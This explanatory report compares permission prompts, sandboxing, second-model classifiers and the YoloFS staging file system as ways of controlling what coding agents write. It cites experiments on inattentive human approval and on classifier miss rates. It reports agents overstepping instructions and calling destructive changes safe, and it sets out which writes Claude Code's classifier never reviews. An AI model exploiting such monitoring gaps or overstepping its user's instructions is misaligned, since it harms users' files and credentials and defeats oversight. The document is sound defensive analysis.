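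Some of the approvals Yan counts as failures may have reflected what participants actually wanted. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many people might welcome. It is harder to defend the 12 participants, about a third, who let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. That deletion is the closest any of these experiments comes to a harmful file operation.

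Yan also had 35 people set standing rules before the assistant started. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were asked about. The comparison with the first group isn't exact, because people who had chosen "never" didn't see those prompts. But the result shows that people who want to be asked don't necessarily review strictly. Participants in every group felt they had a lot of control.

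The results of the experiments are far apart:

| Experiment | Unwanted actions among the requests | Unwanted actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, shell commands | One in a session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined effect stated | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

The gap is probably partly due to how rare the unwanted actions were. Someone who sees a suspicious request every few minutes has reason to keep reading, while Ana might answer prompts for weeks before one matters. Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, whereas Anthropic's testers had to interpret a command. Ana's case has something in common with both, since a harmful write would be rare but a diff is easier to read than a shell script.

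These studies are strong evidence that inattentive approval is common. Developers report it, and Anthropic's large test found it even when the command was plainly dangerous. But none of the studies measures how many harmful file writes people stop in ordinary work. That number depends on how often agents propose such writes, which the approval logs don't show, and on how often people refuse them, which no experiment has tested with diffs of real project files. The 290 reports of file misuse don't provide the number either, because people have little reason to report a harmful write that they refused.

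## Which writes should be allowed, asked about or held for review?

Since people read only some prompts carefully, a harness should save its prompts for the writes where the user's judgement matters most. Harnesses can ask the user before every write, let the agent write freely within chosen directories, or have a second model review writes in the user's place. They can also stage the agent's changes, leaving the real files unchanged until the user accepts the new versions. Products often combine these designs.

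### One session under four designs

Suppose Ana asks the agent to add discount codes to the shop, and it makes 120 writes. Of these, 110 change ordinary project files, 6 change protected paths inside the project, such as Git hooks, and 4 change files outside the project. These numbers are invented for illustration, as is the 10 seconds Ana spends on each approval prompt.

At 10 seconds per request, asking Ana about all 120 writes would take 20 minutes, while asking only about the last 10 would take 100 seconds. The 20 minutes doesn't include time the agent spends waiting while Ana is away from her desk.

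If a second model reviews those 10 writes instead, Ana will usually see no prompt. With staging, she reads each changed file once, at the end, however many times the agent rewrote it. If the 120 writes leave 30 files changed and she spends 20 seconds on each, that takes 10 minutes. She would do much of this reading anyway before committing the code to Git.

| Design | Ana's time | Harm it can prevent | Harm it leaves possible | Set-up |
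|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before every write | 20 minutes | Any write she recognises as wrong | Bad writes she approves without noticing | None |
| Free writing in chosen directories | 100 seconds | Bad writes outside them or to protected paths | Damage to the other files inside them | Choosing the directories, and a sandbox for shell commands |
| Review by a second model | Usually none | Many risky commands and outside writes | Anything it misjudges or doesn't review | Little |
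| Staging | 10 minutes, at the end | Any file change she rejects | Leaked data, and bad changes she accepts | A special file system or a separate copy |

Suppose one of the 110 ordinary writes replaces half of `cart.py` with placeholder code. If the harness asks about every write, Ana has a chance to catch this one, but she sees it among 120 similar prompts. If the agent can write freely, the change goes through, and she depends on her tests and Git. A second model won't catch it either if it works like Claude Code's, which skips ordinary edits in the project. Staging shows her the change at the end, along with 29 other changed files.

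If one of the 4 outside writes would overwrite her tax records instead, every design gives her or the second model a chance to stop it. The main argument for free writing is that it provides this chance with a twelfth as many prompts.

### Free writing in practice

PegasusAI Studio is a web service where scientists use coding agents to build and run large computations. In *Pegasus AI Studio*, Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026) say the agents edit files in the user's workflow and data directories without a prompt, but always ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory. The researchers worried that an unprompted write to a shell start-up file or the agent's own settings could change what the agent is allowed to do. The agents also need approval to submit a computation to the shared machines, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands.

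The service has two other levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the agent only proposes changes and the user applies them, and at the highest, the agent acts without confirmation. Thareja and colleagues haven't moved any of the restricted actions to the highest level because they want evidence that an agent can carry them out reliably without correction. The service records whether each failed run later succeeded and asks the user whether the agent's advice helped, but no user answers had been collected when they wrote the paper.

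The prompts didn't stop agents from doing substantial work. With the user's approval, one agent repaired a failed reconstruction of the Event Horizon Telescope's black hole images, and a complete run succeeded less than an hour after the first failure. However, most users so far have been the service's developers and their collaborators, and the paper doesn't count prompts or harmful writes. The paper shows that people can work with this division of the home directory, but not how much damage it prevents.

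Dividing files by location also has a weakness, because a data directory may contain measurements that nobody can repeat, and the agent can edit those as freely as a script. Keeping the originals read-only and letting the agent work on copies would remove that risk.

OpenAI's own programmers work under a similar arrangement, in which Codex can write freely anywhere in `~/development`. In the settings that OpenAI (2026) published in May, administrators require Codex to stay in its sandbox, and users can't override this. A reviewing model handles requests to act outside it. Some commands can run outside the sandbox without approval, and the published examples of these only read information, such as the list of proposed changes on GitHub.

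OpenAI also logs prompts, approvals and tool results. When security software flags something unusual on a programmer's machine, another AI agent uses these logs to work out what the user asked for, and the security team reviews its analysis. This helps explain a bad write, but only after it has happened.

In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported that sandboxing, which lets an agent write within a set area without asking, had cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. At the time, Claude Code asked before most edits and commands by default. Sessions now usually start in auto mode, so the figure is a poor guide to current use.

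### Review by a second model

Claude Code's auto mode skips review for ordinary edits in the project, so its classifier would review only 10 of the 120 writes in Ana's session.

According to Anthropic, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's `CLAUDE.md` and the agent's tool calls, except those that only read or search. It doesn't receive the results of tool calls. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer, leaning towards blocking. If it flags an action, the classifier re-examines the same information, reasoning step by step before it decides.

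By default, the classifier blocks commands that would irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session. It also blocks forced deletion of a whole directory when the target is a variable whose value it can't determine. Before a command such as `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes, Claude Code runs `git status` and shows the classifier what would be lost.

These safeguards cover only the actions that reach the classifier. The classifier reviews a shell command to delete `.env`, but not a `Write` call that replaces the file's contents, because `.env` is in the working directory and isn't a protected path. If Ana says "don't touch `.env`" in conversation, the classifier treats that as a reason to block an action, but it still can't block a write it doesn't review. Her deny rule covers both cases.

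Anthropic lets ordinary edits through without a check because users can review them through version control. This works for `cart.py`, but the exemption also covers `.env`, which Git ignores, so users can't use Git to see or undo changes to it.

In auto mode, some writes still need a person's approval, including any that match an ask rule and any that follow a link out of the working directories without an allow rule. If Ana has turned on the setting that prevents automatic approval outside those directories, every write there needs approval too. After repeated blocks, the harness goes back to prompting her for approval, and auto mode resumes once she approves an action.

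Ana can also open a list of blocked actions and retry one with her own approval. For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves.

### How often the second model is wrong

Anthropic has published several error rates for the classifier. The first three rows come from an earlier version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

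| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real actions in which Claude overstepped its instructions | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands, also shown to human testers | Missed 11% |
| Synthetic attacks designed by Apollo Research, a safety organisation | Missed 12%, then 7% after improvements |

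The 17% figure is the most relevant to an agent that goes too far while trying to help, but it is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

The rates also reflect a choice about which errors to accept. The fast filter alone missed only 6.6% of the overstepping actions, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. If the errors were independent, it would wrongly block at least one of Ana's 10 reviewed writes in 59% of sessions like hers. Adding the second stage lowers this to 4%. Both estimates are probably too low for her session, because writes to protected paths look riskier than the average tool call.

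In Anthropic's test, the classifier judged the same commands as the human testers. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, and they refused only 6 that it allowed. If the testers had checked the commands the classifier allowed, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. Reviewers who approve out of habit add almost nothing, though more attentive reviewers with clearer prompts might add much more.

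Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. In 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent took a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This is weaker evidence than the controlled test because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, which are presumably much riskier than ordinary ones.

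Auto mode could make Ana more or less safe, depending on what she would do without it. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who skip permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully. Its August figures show that a quarter of interactive sessions start in `bypassPermissions` mode, so many users skip these checks. Auto mode also suspends allow rules broad enough to run any code, such as one for every Python command, so those commands go to the classifier.

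According to OpenAI, Codex uses a second model to review only the actions that its sandbox doesn't already permit. This reviewer either approves the agent's request or tells the agent to find a safer way or ask the user. OpenAI says sessions with this reviewer stop for a person about 200 times less often than in manual approval mode.

OpenAI reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox in a sample of internal work from March 2026. Counting the actions that stayed inside the sandbox, 99.93% of all actions went ahead. These figures imply that about 8% of actions reached the reviewer, close to the 10 in 120 in Ana's session. The sample consisted of requests that users had approved, so the 99.1% shows how rarely the reviewer blocks such requests but does not measure how much harm it prevents.

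None of these tests measures file writes separately. Anthropic says that any probabilistic defence will miss something, and that it has put most of its engineering effort into limiting what the agent can reach.

### How YoloFS stages changes

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that sits between the agent's commands and the real disk. Suppose Ana uses it with Claude Code, and the agent runs `tools/setup_dev.py`, the script that resets `.env` and adds a line to `.bashrc`.

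1. A hook in Claude Code makes the command run inside YoloFS, so every file the script opens goes through it.
2. The script writes placeholders to `.env`. YoloFS puts the new text in its own store and shows the script that version. The real `.env` doesn't change.
3. The script tries to open `.bashrc`, which is outside the project. YoloFS pauses it and asks Ana, giving the path, the operation and the name of the program. She refuses and chooses not to be asked again.
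4. When the command ends, YoloFS takes a snapshot and tells the agent that `.env` changed and that the attempt on `.bashrc` failed.
5. The agent can keep the change to `.env` or return to the snapshot from before the command.
6. At the end of the session, Ana reviews the remaining changes and either commits them to the real disk or discards them. She can also leave them staged for later.

YoloFS doesn't let the agent commit its own changes, answer its own requests or edit the rules. It detects calls from the agent's side and rejects these operations.

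YoloFS keeps track of staged changes in a table called the override tree. An entry for a path *p* holds the number of a staged file, another location on the real disk, or a mark that the file no longer exists. When a program opens *p*, YoloFS uses the entry if there is one, and otherwise opens the real file at *p*. Deleting a file only adds a mark, and renaming one only changes where the new path leads. Older systems that stage changes, such as Linux's OverlayFS, copy a file's whole contents to rename it, which is slow for large files.

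A separate journal records every change to the table, and a snapshot is a marker in that journal. If the agent later writes to a file staged before the snapshot, YoloFS makes a new copy and keeps the old one. To return to a snapshot, YoloFS replays the relevant part of the journal to rebuild the table as it was then. It keeps the abandoned steps, so the agent can go back to them if undoing them was a mistake, and Ana can see what the agent tried.

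### Rules that the user refines along the way

Ana can give any file or directory one of five policies:

| Policy | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| `allow` | Allowed | Allowed, but staged |
| `write-ask` | Allowed | Asks Ana |
| `read-only` | Allowed | Refused |
| `ask` | Asks Ana | Asks Ana |
| `deny` | Refused | Refused |

In YoloFS, a path without its own policy inherits the policy of its nearest parent directory. Ana could set her home directory to `ask`, the shop to `allow` and `.env` to `read-only`, so that the tests could still load the passwords. The most specific rule applies, whereas in Claude Code a broad deny rule overrides a narrower allow rule. YoloFS applies these policies to any program that opens the file, so a script can't avoid them.

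She doesn't need to write all this in advance, because YoloFS pauses a program the first time it tries to access a file that needs a decision and prompts her for one. If she doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access. She can turn her answer into a rule, which applies from the next access onward, including in later sessions in the project. With bubblewrap or a container, she would have to restart the command to give it access to another directory.

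Prompting the user about a specific path is better than letting a whole command run outside a sandbox, because her answer covers only the path she saw. YoloFS would still prompt her about any other file or directory she hadn't decided on.

Staging can't undo effects outside the file system. If a program reads a key and sends it to a stranger, discarding the session's changes won't undo the leak, so YoloFS has to control reads before they happen. Discarding changes also can't undo an email or an order sent to a supplier.

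Ana's editor also runs outside YoloFS, so it shows the old files until she commits. If she edits `cart.py` while the agent has a different version staged, someone has to combine the two. Zhong and colleagues leave such conflicts between sessions to other systems. Installing YoloFS takes some work, since it runs in the Linux kernel and supports versions 6.8 and 7.0. Speed is less of a concern. In a test that built the Linux kernel and applied a series of changes, YoloFS was as fast as an ordinary file system, except that it took 3.5 extra seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

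### Eleven commands with hidden damage

Zhong and colleagues tested whether agents would notice hidden damage from routine commands. They prepared 11 projects of 10 to 41 lines of code and asked agents to do ordinary jobs, such as running a formatter. Each command also did something destructive, such as deleting source files. With YoloFS, Claude Code received a list of changed files after each command but no instruction to look for damage.

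Claude noticed the damage and undid it in 8 of the 11 tasks. In the other 3, it accepted the changes, but they remained staged, so the user could still reject them.

| What the agent could inspect beforehand | Tasks | Undone by the agent | Left for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| One readable script | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A build file that called another script | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A chain of three or more scripts or build files | 2 | 2 | 0 |
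| A compiled program without its source code | 3 | 2 | 1 |

How well the command hid its behaviour made little difference, because Claude could judge by the changed files. Claude failed when the damage looked like part of the job. One deployment script copied the source code to a new directory and deleted the original, which Claude took for normal deployment. In another task, an installation script overwrote `.env` with default values, and Claude called the result safe and expected. `setup_dev.py` does almost exactly this to Ana's passwords, so she couldn't count on the agent to undo it and would have to notice `.env` in the final review.

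Without YoloFS, Claude Code and Copilot each let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in one, though not the same one. Gemini caused damage in 9 and failed to run the command in the other 2. Codex asked the user every time because its sandbox had stopped the command, but the prompt showed only the command, so the user would have had little reason to refuse.

The result is encouraging, but the test had only 11 tasks, which the researchers designed themselves. The projects were also small, which made a missing file easy to spot. In a real build that changes thousands of files, the list would be much longer. Every command was harmful, so the test couldn't show how often an agent would undo legitimate changes by mistake.

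### Interruptions in 112 routine tasks

A second experiment covered 112 harmless tasks. Each was a single operation, such as copying or deleting a file, inside the project, outside it or through a symlink. The researchers told the agents to use shell commands so differences between built-in tools wouldn't affect the comparison. An interaction was any prompt that the user had to answer before the agent could continue.

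| System | Tasks completed | Interactions per task | Inside the project | Outside the project | Through a symlink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.2 |

A program stood in for the user and always answered "allow", adding "don't ask again" where it could. The experiment therefore measures interruption but not safety, and a system that permitted everything without asking would have received the best possible score.

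The count also leaves out the final review, where the YoloFS user decides whether to commit the changes. This review may take a moment after a single file operation, but in Ana's session it could take 10 minutes. YoloFS interrupted the work about as often as Codex did, so its advantage over Codex is that users can undo changes and that its prompts name a file.

Most of the difference from Claude Code came from tasks inside the project, where YoloFS never asked. The researchers used Claude Code 2.1.45, released before auto mode became the default, so Claude Code would probably ask less often today. The high completion rate suggests that agents rarely undo harmless changes by mistake, at least in tasks this simple.

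### What Git and backups can restore

Staging is useful because Ana can reverse a write until she accepts it. Git and backups also let her reverse writes, and she probably has both already. Once she has committed `cart.py`, she can restore it in seconds, so a prompt before each edit adds little protection.

Git restores only what someone has committed. It has no copy of Ana's tax records, which are outside the repository, or of `.env`, which it ignores. It also can't recover any changes she made to `cart.py` this morning but hasn't committed. An unrestricted agent could even delete Git's history, which is stored in an ordinary directory, `.git`, though a copy on GitHub would survive.

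Ana can list the files that Git ignores before she starts a session:

```bash
cd /home/ana/shop
git status --ignored --short
```

Ignored files appear with `!!` in front. Most are probably installed packages and build results, which she can recreate. Those she can't recreate, such as `.env`, need a deny rule or a copy somewhere the agent can't write.

A backup can cover ignored files and the rest of Ana's home directory, but it misses any changes made since it last ran. If it runs at midnight and the agent overwrites the spreadsheet at six in the evening, she loses the day's work. An agent running under her account can also alter backups on any drive that the account can write to. Some file systems, such as ZFS and Btrfs, can take frequent snapshots, but rolling back a whole disk could also discard changes Ana has made herself since the snapshot.

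Restoring a file from Git or a backup doesn't reverse what happened while the bad version was in place. After `.env` is restored, the shop still hasn't been paid for the orders it accepted with a test key. Restoring `.bashrc` doesn't undo the commands it has already run.

### A rule for choosing

A prompt is worth its cost when it prevents more harm, on average, than it takes in time. For a given kind of write, let *p* be the chance that the write is harmful, *c* the chance that Ana would refuse a harmful one, *L* the loss if it went ahead, and *k* the cost of answering the prompt. Measuring both costs in time, the harness should ask if

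*pcL* > *k*, or equivalently *L* > *k*/(*pc*).

Suppose one edit in a thousand to an ordinary project file is harmful, and Ana would catch half of those. With *k* at 10 seconds, a prompt saves time only if a bad edit would take her more than 20,000 seconds, about five and a half hours, to fix. Restoring `cart.py` from Git takes far less. If she caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the threshold would rise to about 20 hours.

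Now suppose the agent wants to write outside the project during a task that gives it no reason to. If one such write in 20 is harmful, a prompt is worthwhile once the loss exceeds 400 seconds, or just under seven minutes. The values of *p* are guesses, since nobody has measured them, but the formula shows how each consideration affects the decision. Location affects *p*, because a write far from the task is more likely to be a mistake. Reversibility and the severity of a mistake determine *L*. Besides taking time, unnecessary prompts can lower *c* for the prompts that matter.

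Asking isn't the only alternative to allowing. If Ana would refuse a write every time, a deny rule is better, because she can't approve it by accident. If a bad write would be costly but does no harm until she accepts it, holding it for review lets the agent keep working. For the session on discount codes, this leads to the following choices:

| File | Can Ana undo a bad write? | What it could cost | Choice |
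|---|---|---|---|
| `src/cart.py` | Yes, if she has committed it | Wrong totals until she notices | Allow |
| `.env` | Only from her own copy | Lost keys or unpaid orders | Deny |
| `deploy.yml` | Yes, until she pushes it to GitHub | Stolen publishing credentials | Hold for review before the push |
| `.bashrc` | The text, but not commands that have run | Any command under her account | Deny |
| `tax.xlsx` | Only from a backup | Permanent loss | Deny |

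Which writes to allow, ask about or hold for review depends on the task. If Ana asks the agent to sort out her tax records, it has to write to `tax.xlsx`. She should copy the file beforehand or stage the changes, because a prompt before each edit wouldn't help her recover from one she wrongly approved.

Holding `deploy.yml` for review works only if the agent can't push the change itself. In auto mode, Claude Code's classifier normally allows pushes to the project's own repository, though it checks them for problems such as exposed secrets. Ana would need an ask rule for pushes, such as `Bash(git push *)`, or she could keep her existing ask rule for the file, which prompts her for each edit.

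If she leaves the agent running overnight, a prompt in Manual mode would stop the work until morning because nobody would be there to answer it. `dontAsk` mode would refuse the write and let the agent continue with something else. If the agent has to change a file but she wants to see the change first, the agent can stage it and keep working, and she can decide when she returns.
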